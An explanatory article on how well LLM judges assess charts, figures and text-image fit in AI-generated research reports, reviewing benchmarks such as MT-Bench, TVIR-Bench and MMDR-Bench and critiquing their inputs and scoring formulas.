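# Can LLM judges assess charts, figures and text-image integration in generated documents?

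## LLM judges and the text-based evidence behind them

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare pieces of writing in place of a human rater. Companies and researchers use these judges to grade output that has no single right answer, from chat replies to the long, cited reports of deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web in many steps and write up what they find. Many of these documents are now interleaved reports, in which text alternates with charts, tables or images meant to support it. Suppose a paragraph in a report on the US electric vehicle market states that sales grew in every quarter of the year, but the bar chart directly below it shows a fall in the last quarter. If the prose is fluent and the citations are correct, a judge that grades only the writing will probably give the report a high mark, even though an analyst who looks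 at the chart will stop trusting the page.

It is still unclear whether LLM judges can catch faults of this kind, or more broadly whether they can assess text-image integration, which is how far a figure matches, supports and adds to the text around it. Some judges are multimodal, meaning that they accept images as well as text, so nothing rules the task out in principle. But the case for trusting LLM judges began with studies of text, and it helps to know what those studies measured before applying their findings to anything else.

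### What an LLM judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. Evaluators can add a reference solution to either. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing six systems takes 15 pairings per question and comparing 28 takes 378. Single-answer grading needs only one judgement per answer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores tend to shift when evaluators swap the judge model.

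A checklist breaks the judge's task into smaller questions. Evaluators write a rubric, which sets the criteria and scale, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judges for open-ended tasks commonly take one criterion at a time and write a short critique before giving a true-or-false verdict. Some evidence supports limiting verdicts to two options. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of deep research reports with 2,593 criteria, judges and human annotators reached an agreement score of 0.72 to 0.76 (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) on yes-or-no verdicts. Allowing partial credit lowered the score by about 20 points. Some of the drop occurs because three options leave more room to disagree than two, but the gain from a simpler question is large enough to explain why checklists have spread.

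A program can check a multiple-choice answer or a number, but it cannot mark an open-ended document. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text, which does not help when two good reports on the same question may share few sentences. Human experts can judge such reports, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators have therefore turned to LLM judges. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) found that most methods for evaluating long generated reports rely on them, but it still called reliable evaluation of such reports an open problem.

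### The original validation on chat answers

Much of the early confidence in LLM judges comes from an experiment with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and the humanities. Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions and collected answers from six chat models. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, judged the answers in pairs, producing about 3,000 votes. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

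That result made LLM judges respectable, but the same paper contains most of the reasons to be careful with it. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models of very different quality. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. When grading maths answers, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The wrong answers misled it even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. Supplying a reference solution cut the failures to 3 in 20.

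The maths result is more relevant to figures than the headline number is, because checking a chart against a paragraph is a similar task. The judge has to work out the values itself instead of accepting the description in the text. GPT-4 is now an old model and the exact failure rates are out of date, but the weakness came from the task as much as from the model.

### From chat answers to long reports

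MT-Bench answers average 194 tokens. A deep research report can run to 10,000 tokens or more, and a rater has to assess its organisation, coverage and consistency across sections. Several groups have therefore validated LLM judges again on reports.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, assembled 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first writes criteria and weights for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then scores the report side by side with a reference report. If S(target) and S(reference) are the two weighted totals, the final score is

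S(target) / (S(target) + S(reference)),

so that 0.5 means the report is level with the reference. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that scored reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks.

For validation, three experts scored reports from four agents on each of 50 of the Chinese tasks. The judge and the experts preferred the same report in 71.33% of pairs. With the same model, a plain scoring prompt reached 58.89%, so the prompt design raised agreement by about 12 percentage points. The experts agreed with one another on 68.44% of pairs, which makes their preferences a noisy target, and a judge can exceed that rate without being especially good.

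Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that the human-rated set Du and colleagues released consists of 200 Chinese reports stored as plain text, without figures, tables or layout. The 71.33% is therefore not direct evidence about charts.

Chen and colleagues built a more realistic companion set of 640 expert-scored reports in Chinese and English, kept in their original Word format. Across judge models and prompts, average accuracy at reproducing expert preferences was 0.646 on the plain strings and 0.446 on the Word documents. They give 0.5 as the random baseline for pairs. Length probably doesn't explain the gap, since the median report in both sets has about 9,600 tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that realistic document structure and the mix of languages may explain it. The raters and tasks also differ, so the 20-point gap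 cannot be attributed to figures. Still, it shows that a good result on one set of reports can fail to carry over to another set of nominally the same kind.

One of the study's failure cases illustrates how this happens. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in a chemistry program when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, most of it general background, with a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max, the judge with the best average in the study, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that gives high scores for length and tidy structure rather than substance might well overrate a page full of attractive charts too, although this example does not test that.

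In *LiveResearchBench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks that require live web search, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) examined what goes wrong when LLM judges are simply asked for a grade. Their conference slides report that a naive judge, told to rate reports from 1 to 5 against a rubric, agreed with human judgment less than 50% of the time. The paper puts agreement below 60% for a single rating on a fixed scale such as 0 to 10, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 as judges. Wang and colleagues explain that once a model had formed a favourable overall view, it rarely went through the report in detail, so it missed errors and inflated the score.

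Their remedy was to split the grade into parts and give each part its own procedure. Checklists cover presentation and coverage, the judge counts specific errors for consistency and missing citations, and pairwise comparison handles depth of analysis. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement for these procedures, but the figures measure different things. For presentation, a human expert first answered the checklist question alone, then read the answers and reasons of three LLM judges and chose the preferred ones. That choice included Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 98.3% of the time. For consistency, the figure is the share of 128 contradictions flagged by the judges that were real, which was 82%. It would not reflect a contradiction that both judges missed, such as one between a chart and its paragraph.

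Only one of the ten questions on the presentation checklist concerns figures, namely whether each figure or table contains complete data or a valid visual element. A report with no figures passes automatically, and the prompt instructs the judge to ignore the accuracy of the content. A sample task on the project page by Wang and colleagues, similar to the case above, calls for a report on the US electric vehicle market and specifies tables or charts for quantitative comparisons. The eight coverage questions for that task deal with topics such as market size, drivers, challenges and competitors, and none mentions a table or a chart. A report that left out every chart would therefore lose no points on either checklist, and a well-formed chart that contradicted the accompanying text would pass the presentation item.

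In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated three reports for each of 120 queries and compared an LLM judge's ranking of them with that of human experts. The two rankings matched exactly in 61.11% of cases. This is a stricter test than those behind the 71% and 85% figures, because one misplaced report spoils the match and random ordering would succeed only one time in six. However, Fan and colleagues had already adjusted the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to expert scores on reports for the same 120 queries, so the ranking was not a clean test on unseen material. They assessed only text and tables, leaving images and charts for future work.

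### What agreement on text is evidence of

Agreement between LLM judges and human raters on chat answers and text reports doesn't establish that the judges can assess figures. An agreement rate measures how often a particular judge and particular raters preferred the same documents when they looked for particular qualities. In MT-Bench, the documents were short answers and the raters were mostly graduate students. The validation by Du and colleagues used Chinese reports without pictures, which experts scored on four qualities of text.

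Even for text alone, agreement between LLM judges and people depends on how it is measured. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared the verdicts of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers to scientific questions, with human preferences. Accuracy could differ between ranking whole systems and judging single answers, and it varied with the annotators' expertise. If agreement changes with the raters, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same when evaluators add charts and figures.

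There is a reasonable argument for extrapolating from text to figures. Seeing that "grew in every quarter" conflicts with four quarterly numbers takes the same reasoning whether the numbers come from a sentence or a bar chart, and many current judge models accept images. But the extrapolation also assumes that the model can reliably read the numbers from an image, and that it will do so even when the surrounding prose already offers a plausible account. Studies of plain text cannot test either assumption, so they do not show whether LLM judges are good or bad at figures, and finding out requires giving the judge figures to assess.

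### Three separate things to assess in a figure

Such a test also has to define a good figure, and "visual quality" conflates three things that can vary independently.

Judging a figure in a generated document involves three criteria. The first is visual quality, which depends on whether the labels are readable, the layout is coherent and the image is sharp. The second is accuracy, such as whether the bars in a sales chart match the numbers in the source that the report cites. The third is fit with the text, which covers whether the figure supports the claim beside it and whether it adds anything that the words do not already convey.

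The electric vehicle report shows why the distinction matters. Its chart may be perfectly legible, but it shows a fall in the last quarter where the paragraph reports growth. The paragraph is wrong if the cited source records a fall, and the chart is wrong if the source records growth. A judge that sees only the page can notice the contradiction, but it needs the source to tell which is wrong.

*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives separate scores for Figure Quality, Chart-Source Consistency and Figure-Context Integration. On a scale of 0 to 100, xAI's Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch received 80.43 for the quality of its figures, 46.76 for their integration with the text and 5.75 for the consistency of its charts with their sources. Genspark Deep Research had the highest figure quality score of any system, 92.87, but received 40.28 for consistency with sources. These scores come largely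 from an LLM judge, so they cannot prove that the judge is right about any single chart. They suggest, however, that a single combined score for visuals would hide charts' inconsistency with their sources, the failure that matters most to someone relying on the numbers.

### Two benchmarks of reports with figures

Much of the evidence on judging figures comes from two 2026 benchmarks. They use images from different sources, which affects what their judges have to do.

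Ma and colleagues built TVIR-Bench to test whether a system can produce a report that interleaves text and visuals. Its 100 tasks, 50 in Chinese and 50 in English, cover ten domains with an emphasis on technology and finance. A domain expert proposed each topic, a language model drafted the task and three experts reviewed it, checking among other things that suitable images and chart data were publicly available. The system must find images on the web and generate charts from real data, and each visual has to serve a specific part of the analysis. Ma and colleagues tested nine systems. Six are commercial products, including Gemini-3-Pro Deep Research, which writes only text and so has no visual scores. The other three are versions of their own agent, TVIR-Agent, which took the top three places overall. The judge is GPT-5.2, which also extracts the claims, citations and figures from each report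 before scoring them. This choice is slightly questionable because GPT-5.2 was among the weaker judges in Chen and colleagues' tests on long text, though they did not test it on figures.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (MMDR-Bench; Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in 19 domains, prepared from a pool of more than 98,000 real user queries. Each task pairs a written query with a small set of images that the system must interpret in a cited report. Forty "Daily" tasks use casual pictures such as screenshots, and 100 "Research" tasks use charts, tables and diagrams. The benchmark covers 28 systems: four text-only models, 20 multimodal models with or without web search, and four deep research agents. Gemini-2.5-Pro is the main judge. Writing quality counts for 20% of the overall score, and evidence, meaning citation support and faithful use of the supplied images, counts for 50%. The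 remaining 30% depends on whether images in the finished report match the statements about them. The two highest-scoring systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro (50.59 out of 100) and Gemini Deep Research (49.41), both come from Google, as does the main judge.

The MMDR-Bench results offer indirect evidence on whether models that handle text well can also assess figures. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.22 for the insightfulness of its reports but 45.71 for fidelity to the images it had been given, while GPT-4o scored 68.41 and 10.04. Huang and colleagues also compared a text-only Qwen model with its vision-enabled counterpart. The vision-enabled model was more faithful to the images overall but made more errors of detail, misreading numerals, dates, labels and table cells. Judging a report is a different task from writing one, and may be easier because a judge can concentrate on one chart and one claim. Still,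 these models belong to the same families that evaluators use as judges, and their ability to write good prose did not ensure that they read images accurately.

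## What the judge is given to read

A multimodal judge can assess a figure only if the prompt includes it. In both TVIR-Bench and MMDR-Bench, some image-related scores come from prompts that contain no images. Evaluators seldom give a judge the finished document as a reader would see it. They convert the file, extract the figures, sometimes cut the text, and choose what goes into each prompt. Any of these steps can hide an error in the document from the judge, however well the model reads charts.

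As a test case, suppose quarterly sales in the electric vehicle report were 300,000, 320,000, 350,000 and 310,000. The bar chart correctly shows the fall at the end, but the caption and the paragraph above it both say that sales rose in every quarter.

### Converting the file

The TVIR-Bench judge takes reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that represents each figure as a one-line link to an image file. Two of the six commercial systems, Claude-4.5-Sonnet with search and Genspark, deliver their reports only as web pages, so Ma and colleagues converted those to Markdown. They checked that the conversion kept all the text, left citations pointing to the right sources, and saved every chart and image as a file linked from the correct place.

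Even a careful conversion to Markdown loses the layout, including how large the chart was, whether it sat beside its paragraph or a screen below it, and whether its labels were readable at that size. Saving a web chart as a picture also loses any exact values that appear only when the reader hovers over a bar.

Conversion can damage the text too. For *Deep-Reporter*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 247 tasks from published reports. They converted web pages and PDFs to Markdown with standard tools and cleaned the results by hand. In the prompt for the next step, they still tell the model to ignore the heading levels, because web scraping may have corrupted them. A judge that grades organisation from such a file could mark a system down for a fault the converter introduced.

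### Extracting the figures

GPT-5.2 then lists the figures in each Markdown report. For each one, it records the caption word for word, the link to the image, the related text, and any citation numbers. If the report mentions the figure explicitly, as in "Figure 2 shows", the related text is the passage that mentions and explains it. Otherwise, the model copies the text around the figure and marks where the figure was.

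This rule determines which claims the judge can compare with the chart. A paragraph that cites the sales chart by number is included in the prompt with the chart. If the executive summary also contains a promise of "uninterrupted growth" but does not mention the figure, no prompt includes that promise with the chart.

The rule for citations is stricter. The model records only the citation numbers that appear in the caption or legend, and a chart with no usable citation scores zero for Chart-Source Consistency. A chart the judge checks gets at least 10 out of 100, however many contradictions it contains. Grok's average of 5.75 is below that minimum, so much of the low score must come from reports that had no charts or whose charts lacked a usable citation.

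To test the extraction, Ma and colleagues annotated 90 reports by hand, ten from each of the nine systems. The model found every figure and every reference entry, with no false positives. For pairs of factual statements and their citations, precision was 99.55% and recall 99.20%. Extraction from tidy Markdown is evidently reliable, but the test covers only this step, and Ma and colleagues give no error rate for the conversion before it.

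They also retrieved the text of the cited web pages, succeeding 96.53% of the time. Because they collected only text, the judge could not check quarterly sales figures against a source that publishes them only as a chart.

### Cutting the text to length

Some prompts contain only the beginning of the report. In MMDR-Bench, the call that scores writing quality includes only the first 14,000 characters. In English, that is about 2,300 words, or 3,500 tokens at four characters per token, roughly a third of a 10,000-token report. Web addresses and image links count toward this limit. Chinese conveys more content per character, so a Chinese report is cut off later in its argument than an English one.

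The judge scores the readability, insight, coherence and structure of the whole report from this opening. It also lists which standard sections are present, and can get this wrong for a long report because the conclusion comes after the cut. This error doesn't affect the formula-based part of the structure score, because a capitalisation mismatch in the evaluator's code sets that part to zero for every report. Writing quality has a small weight in the total score, which limits the effect of judging only the opening, but a report that starts well and then deteriorates still has an advantage.

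### Whole reports, sections or single figures

Sending the judge a whole report at once uses many tokens. According to Ye and colleagues, a single image can take up thousands. The published reports behind their benchmark average 5,500 tokens of text and 9.5 images, so at 2,000 tokens per image, the images would take up more than three times as many tokens as the text. In their evaluation, judges score image-text coherence and image placement section by section, and assess fluency, repetition and premature endings on the full report.

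Ma and colleagues divide the work more finely. These are the inputs to seven of their judge calls:

| Judge call | Figure included | Text included |
|---|---|---|
| Chart Quality | Yes | None |
| Figure Caption Quality | Yes | Caption |
| Figure-Context Integration | Yes | Passage extracted with the figure |
| Chart-Source Consistency | Yes | Caption and text of the cited pages |
| Instruction Alignment | No | Task, checklist and full report |
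| Multimodal Composition | No | Full report |
| Factual & Logical Consistency | No | Full report |

No call gives the judge the chart together with its caption, the paragraph and the source. The judge grades Multimodal Composition, which covers the layout, number and variety of a report's figures, without seeing any of the figures.

### Captions in place of figures

Ma and colleagues explain this choice in an appendix to *TVIR*. They consider current models unreliable at processing long multimodal reports in a single pass, and warn that a judge can easily hallucinate when given a long text with many figures. For the two report-level metrics that involve visuals, Instruction Alignment and Multimodal Composition, the judge therefore relies mainly on captions and insertion markers (the lines that link to image files). If the task asked for a bar chart of quarterly sales, and the report has a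 working image link captioned "Quarterly sales of electric vehicles", the judge can mark that item as done.

However, a linked file may be missing or corrupted, or the "figure" may be ASCII art or unrendered diagram code. Ma and colleagues replace the link of every unusable visual with an empty value before scoring. Under the prompts for both metrics, only visible figures or non-empty links count, so unusable visuals should no longer earn credit.

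A caption can also be fluent but wrong, so Ma and colleagues reuse the Figure Caption Quality call, in which the judge does receive the image. The judge scores the caption from 1 to 10 on accuracy, clarity, and whether it gives the minimum information needed to interpret the figure. If any score is 6 or lower, the judge writes a replacement using only what the figure supports. A figure without a caption gets one where possible. The later evaluation uses the corrected report.

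The false sales caption should fail this test, since the rubric assigns 1 or 2 to captions that the figure clearly contradicts. The replacement might be "Quarterly sales, with a fall in the fourth quarter". The text-based calls would then have a true description of the chart, which contradicts the paragraph. If the corrected version also goes to the Factual & Logical Consistency call, that judge could catch the conflict without seeing the chart.

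Rewriting the captions is clearly better than trusting those written by the system under evaluation, but it means that the text-based calls grade a report no reader will receive. A system with poor captions loses points for them once, then may score higher on Instruction Alignment because of the judge's better ones. The text-based calls also depend on a single reading of the image. If the judge accepts a false caption at that stage, the error carries over to the text-based calls, which cannot detect it. Ma and colleagues measured the accuracy of the extraction but do not report how often the rewritten captions were correct.

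### Written descriptions of the task images

In MMDR-Bench's Visual Evidence Fidelity check, the judge must decide whether a report interpreted the task's images correctly without seeing the images. It receives the task, the report and a written description of the images. The person preparing the task writes this description, which lists facts anyone can observe in the images, such as the identity of the main object, numbers and table entries, axes and units, trends, or the option selected in a screenshot. Huang and colleagues want the description to contain only what is needed to tell a correct reading from a wrong one.

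The prompt sets four rules:

- Any wrong visual identity is a fail.
- Any claim that something is present when it is not is a fail.
- Missing details are acceptable only if no identity is wrong.
- A score below 6 must be a fail.

The judge returns a score from 0 to 10, a reason and a pass-or-fail label. A score of 6 or more becomes 100, and anything lower becomes 0. The evaluators keep the label only for diagnosis, so a report that the judge scored 7 but labelled a fail would still pass. The result makes up a fifth of the overall benchmark score.

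A judge can catch some errors from the written image descriptions alone. One task supplied a population table for Japan, a plot of unemployment, and a plot of assets and output. A report by Qwen3-VL presented each image as one of the others, for example treating the population table as the unemployment rate. The judge gave the report 1 out of 10. Anyone could reach the same verdict by comparing the author's three descriptions with the report's three headings.

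A pass is weaker evidence, because it does not establish that the system used the images. The four text-only models received the query and the image file names but not the images, yet they passed about 14% to 19% of tasks, more than GPT-4o, which can process images. The tolerance for missing details probably explains part of this, since a report that makes few specific statements about the images gives the judge few errors to find. The query may also reveal what an image contains.

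The description also has gaps. If it gives a chart's title and axes but not the fall in the last quarter, the judge cannot tell that "rose in every quarter" is false. The judge might also treat a correct detail as invented because the description omits it. The check covers only the images supplied with the task. A separate module, MOSAIC, checks the images in the finished report.

### A falling chart with a rising caption

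The electric vehicle chart shows what a judge can find with each kind of input, but not whether a model will find it.

When a caption and its paragraph agree with each other but not with the chart, the page looks consistent to a text-only judge. The judge can find the error only if other text gives the correct numbers, such as a table elsewhere in the report, the cited source or a corrected caption. It can more easily notice a missing caption, a reference to a seventh figure in a report with six, or a caption that contradicts its paragraph.

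When a judge receives one figure at a time, the errors it can find depend on the text that comes with the figure. If a bar chart shows a fall but the text claims a rise, the judge can notice the contradiction when it also receives the caption or paragraph that makes the claim. If it receives only the chart, which is legible and accurate, it has no reason to object. With the chart, the caption and the source, it can establish that the chart is right and the caption is wrong. It still cannot find the same false claim in an executive summary that the prompt leaves out.

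A judge that receives an image of the whole page sees the chart, caption and paragraph together. It could find both mismatches, along with faults it would miss with the other inputs, such as a caption far from its chart or labels too small to read. But the chart fills only part of the image, so the drop from 350,000 to 310,000 may appear as a small difference in height between two bars. The judge still doesn't see the source or the other pages unless the evaluator adds them.

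### The case for and against text stand-ins

Replacing figures with text saves work. In MMDR-Bench, evaluating a report takes an average of 35.48 model calls, including one for Visual Evidence Fidelity and 17.56 for MOSAIC. Evaluators can also reuse descriptions. Ye and colleagues spent about 310 GPU-hours generating captions for 95,000 images and used them in all their experiments. For judging alone, however, the replacement saves only a modest amount of money, since Huang and colleagues put the cost of scoring a report at about 36 cents, including image checks.

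The argument about hallucination is plausible, because comparing two sentences is easier than searching a long document for the one chart bar that contradicts a claim. But Ma and colleagues offer it as a reason for their design and report no comparison between a judge that reads captions and one that receives the full illustrated report. The argument also depends on the limits of current models, so it could soon be out of date.

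The better argument for giving the judge a fixed description is that people can check its verdicts. If the judge fails a report for stating a rise where the description records a fall, a person can compare the two sentences. If the description is wrong, its author can correct it for every later evaluation. A fixed description does not make the verdicts consistent, though. When the same judge graded the same reports repeatedly, its pass-or-fail decisions matched only 73.3% of the time.

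A description can also be richer than a caption. *Multimodal DeepResearcher* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart in four parts: its layout, its scales, its data, and the design of its bars, lines or other marks. A multimodal model writes the description, which then replaces the image in the report. Yang and colleagues devised the format to give models examples of good illustrated reports, not for judging, but it could help a judge because a program can redraw the chart from the description. If the new chart differs from the original in some important way, the description has lost or changed something.

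Still, a written chart specification can contain the right data and chart type while the drawn chart has overlapping labels or fails to load. Yang and colleagues note that an earlier system, DataNarrative, generated such specifications, and its developers graded them as proxies for the charts. Yang and colleagues' own system opens each chart in a browser, collects any error messages and takes a screenshot, which a multimodal model then criticises. This cycle runs up to three times.

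Who writes the text also matters. If the judge relies on the report's own captions, its score depends on how the system being graded describes its own charts. If the judge writes the captions, its misreadings carry over into every score based on them. A human description avoids both problems, but someone has to write it before the evaluation. That is feasible in MMDR-Bench, where every system receives the same task images. In TVIR-Bench each system produces its own charts, so people would have to describe every new set by hand. For large numbers of generated charts, evaluators therefore have to use machine-written descriptions or the images themselves. When a claim is as specific as "sales rose in every quarter", sending the chart along with the sentence is safer, because an error in the claim could be lost when the chart is turned into text.

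## How figures and their fit with the text are scored

Evaluators use a formula to turn what a judge notices about a figure into a score, and the choice of formula can change a ranking even when the judge makes no mistakes. In TVIR-Bench, for example, a chart with a false number can score 90 out of 100 for consistency with its source, while a correct chart without a citation scores 0.

Ma and colleagues score each report on five visual metrics and average the scores. The average makes up half of the report's overall score, so each visual metric counts for a tenth. One of the five, Multimodal Composition, is scored from the report's text alone. It is the average of two ratings from 1 to 10, one for the layout and number of figures and one for their variety, divided by ten. The variety rating depends largely on how many kinds of chart the report has. A data-heavy report with four kinds must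 receive 9 or 10. The other four metrics use the figures themselves.

### Figure Quality

Figure Quality combines separate scores for retrieved images and generated charts. A program scores the images without any help from a language model. It measures four properties on a scale from 0 to 1 and combines them:

Q = 0.25 × resolution + 0.15 × aspect ratio + 0.35 × sharpness + 0.25 × contrast

Ma and colleagues used linear regression to set these weights. Expert annotators rated a set of images on the same four properties and on overall quality, and the regression found the weights that best predicted the overall rating. The program averages Q over the report's images, then lowers the result if some are near-duplicates. Q measures only properties of the image file, so a sharp, high-resolution photo of the wrong car would get full marks.

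The judge answers ten yes-or-no questions about each chart. Four concern layout: whether elements overlap, whether they line up, whether anything is cut off, and whether the composition is balanced. Three concern readability: text size, contrast, and whether all characters display correctly. The other three concern excessive decoration, overcrowding and redundant labels. The chart's score is the share of these checks it passes.

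The ten items don't cover whether the axes have labels or units, or whether the vertical axis starts at zero. The chart of electric vehicle sales could pass all ten even if its vertical axis started at 290,000. The last bar, for 310,000, would then be a third as tall as the one before it, for 350,000, although sales fell by only 11%.

The two scores are then weighted by the number of figures of each kind:

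Figure Quality = (images × image score + charts × chart score) / (images + charts)

Suppose a report has three charts that pass 9, 8 and 10 items out of 10, and one image that scores 0.7. The chart score is 0.9, and Figure Quality is (1 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.85. Because the weights depend only on how many images and charts there are, good images can offset a bad chart. A report with nine images at 0.9 and one chart that passes three items gets 0.84, nearly the same score.

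### Captions and context

The judge rates each caption for accuracy, information and clarity, and Figure Caption Quality is the sum of these ratings divided by 30. The report's score is the average over all figures, and a missing caption counts as zero.

When accuracy, information and clarity have equal weight, a false caption can score as high as a true one if it is clear enough. The caption "Sales rose in every quarter" under a chart of falling sales might receive 2 for accuracy, 5 for information and 9 for clarity. A true but vague caption might receive 6, 4 and 6. Both would score 0.53.

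Figure-Context Integration is the metric closest to text-image integration as a whole. The judge again gives three ratings from 1 to 10:

- **Contextual relevance:** whether the figure shows what the passage is about.
- **Narrative coherence:** whether the text refers to the figure and interprets it. A bare "see Figure 2" earns 5 or 6.
- **Visual information value:** whether the figure conveys something that words could not convey as well.

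The formula is the same as for captions, and a figure with no accompanying passage gets zero.

These ratings cover much of what makes a figure useful, but they don't require a judge to penalize a chart that contradicts its paragraph. The relevance question mentions the "claims" in the text, but the descriptions of its score levels refer only to subject matter. A chart showing a fall in quarterly sales therefore fits the top level even beside a paragraph reporting a rise in the same sales. If the paragraph also discusses the chart at length, the figure will score high on narrative coherence too. A strict judge might still mark it down.

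A different problem with the third rating is that it penalises authors for choosing a simple chart, even when the argument needs nothing more. A few sentences can convey four quarterly values, so a simple bar chart of them would probably get 5 or 6, while a dense heatmap could get 9. The rating is still reasonable as a test for decorative figures.

### Chart-Source Consistency

For this metric, the judge counts the distinct contradictions between a chart, read together with its caption, and the text of the cited pages. If there are N contradictions, the chart scores

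max(1, 10 − N) / 10

and the report's score is the average over its charts. A chart without a usable citation gets zero, as does a report without charts.

Suppose the first of three charts has no contradictions, the second has one and the third has no usable citation. They score 1.0, 0.9 and 0, for an average of 0.63. The third chart loses ten times as much for its missing citation as the second loses for its false number.

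Being strict about citations is defensible, because readers cannot easily check a chart that names no source, and a judge cannot check it at all. But the penalty for false data is very light and does not depend on the size of the error. The judge also counts several symptoms of one mistake as a single contradiction. If an agent plotted the wrong column of a table, so that every bar was false, the chart could still score 0.9.

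The prompt also tells the judge to ignore missing evidence. A sales chart that cites a page with no sales figures therefore scores 1.0, because nothing on the page contradicts it. Adding such a citation to the third chart in the example would raise the report's score from 0.63 to 0.97. Ma and colleagues are stricter with sentences. Under their Citation Support metric, a statement that the cited page does not support gets zero, even if the same number would pass in a chart.

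### Reading the published scores

These are the four scores that depend on the figures themselves, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the eight systems that produced figures:

| System | Figure Quality | Caption Quality | Context Integration | Source Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Thinking DeepSearch | 80.43 | 47.04 | 46.76 | 5.75 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet with search | 90.24 | 61.47 | 53.43 | 67.49 |
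| Perplexity Deep Research | 73.62 | 59.02 | 63.41 | 8.35 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 92.87 | 63.58 | 59.00 | 40.28 |
| Manus-1.6 | 86.27 | 66.14 | 71.03 | 56.02 |
| TVIR-Agent (Qwen3-Max) | 91.71 | 72.44 | 74.56 | 78.63 |
| TVIR-Agent (GLM-4.7) | 84.61 | 70.13 | 73.39 | 77.35 |
| TVIR-Agent (Claude-4.5-Sonnet) | 87.17 | 74.49 | 76.75 | 77.58 |

In the last column, Grok's 5.75 and Perplexity's 8.35 are below the 10-point minimum for a chart with a usable citation, so these scores must include many zeros. They don't show that nearly all of the two systems' charts were false.

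The formula also gives a rough estimate of the share of charts with a usable citation. If cited charts typically had two contradictions each, and so scored 80, then about 7% of Grok's charts and 10% of Perplexity's had a usable citation, counting a report without charts as 0%. The shares could be higher only if cited charts had more contradictions, and even with nine or more in every cited chart, they could not exceed 57.5% for Grok and 83.5% for Perplexity.

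Most of the zeros must have come from reports that had figures. A report without figures also gets zero for Figure Quality, so Grok's average of 80.43 on that metric means that at most a fifth of its reports lacked them. For Perplexity the limit is about a quarter. When a report with figures scored zero, either its charts lacked usable citations or its figures were all retrieved images.

The rule that only citations in a caption or legend count may explain part of this. Ma and colleagues told the commercial systems to put citations "in the main text" and to annotate charts "according to this requirement". A system could reasonably put the citation number at the end of the sentence that introduces the chart, and the chart would score zero. Ma and colleagues designed TVIR-Agent to keep the source addresses for every chart it generates, which probably helps it on this metric.

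The zeros also affect how the systems rank. Claude with search averages 67.30 across all five visual metrics, slightly above Genspark's 65.29. Without Chart-Source Consistency, Genspark leads 71.54 to 67.25.

They may also exaggerate the value of TVIR-Agent's chart generator. When Ma and colleagues removed that component from the Claude version and tested it on 20 tasks, the visual average fell from 78.62 to 60.91. If the resulting reports contained no charts, the automatic zero for Chart-Source Consistency would account for roughly 15 of the roughly 18 points lost. The drop fairly penalizes leaving out charts the task required, but it is weak evidence of how well the charts fitted the text.

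Reporting only Figure Quality would give a misleading picture of how well systems integrate figures with text. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between Figure Quality and Figure-Context Integration is only about 0.17, though eight systems are too few for a precise estimate. Perplexity ranks above Genspark on integration, even though Perplexity has the lowest Figure Quality score and Genspark the highest.

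### Checking the claim against the image

MMDR-Bench instructs systems to embed an image next to any claim that depends on it. Its MOSAIC module then checks whether the statements a report makes about its images match those images.

Huang and colleagues first sort the images into four types: photos, data charts, diagrams and "OCR charts", presumably charts and tables that consist largely of text. Each type has its own formula:

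| Type of image | Score before the formatting factor |
|---|---|
| Data chart or OCR chart | 0.9 × accuracy of data interpretation + 0.1 × claim support |
| Photo | 0.5 × semantic alignment + 0.5 × claim support |
| Diagram | 0.5 × claim support + 0.5 × (1 − hallucination) |

The result is multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for formatting and integration. The report's score is 100 times the average over all items that could be scored, or zero if none could be.

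Claim support comes from a direct question to the judge: does this image support this statement? Instead of simply recording the answer, the evaluator's code looks at the probabilities the model assigned to the first word of its reply. It adds up the probability of "yes", "true" and "correct", and does the same for "no", "false", "incorrect" and "not". The score is

positive / (positive + negative)

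If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.10 and "no" 0.80, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80), or about 0.11.

This score is more useful than a plain yes or no because it shows when the model is unsure. But it reflects the model's confidence, not how well the image supports the sentence, and a model can be certain and wrong. The code also records zero when the call to the model fails, so a low average can include technical failures as well as unsupported claims.

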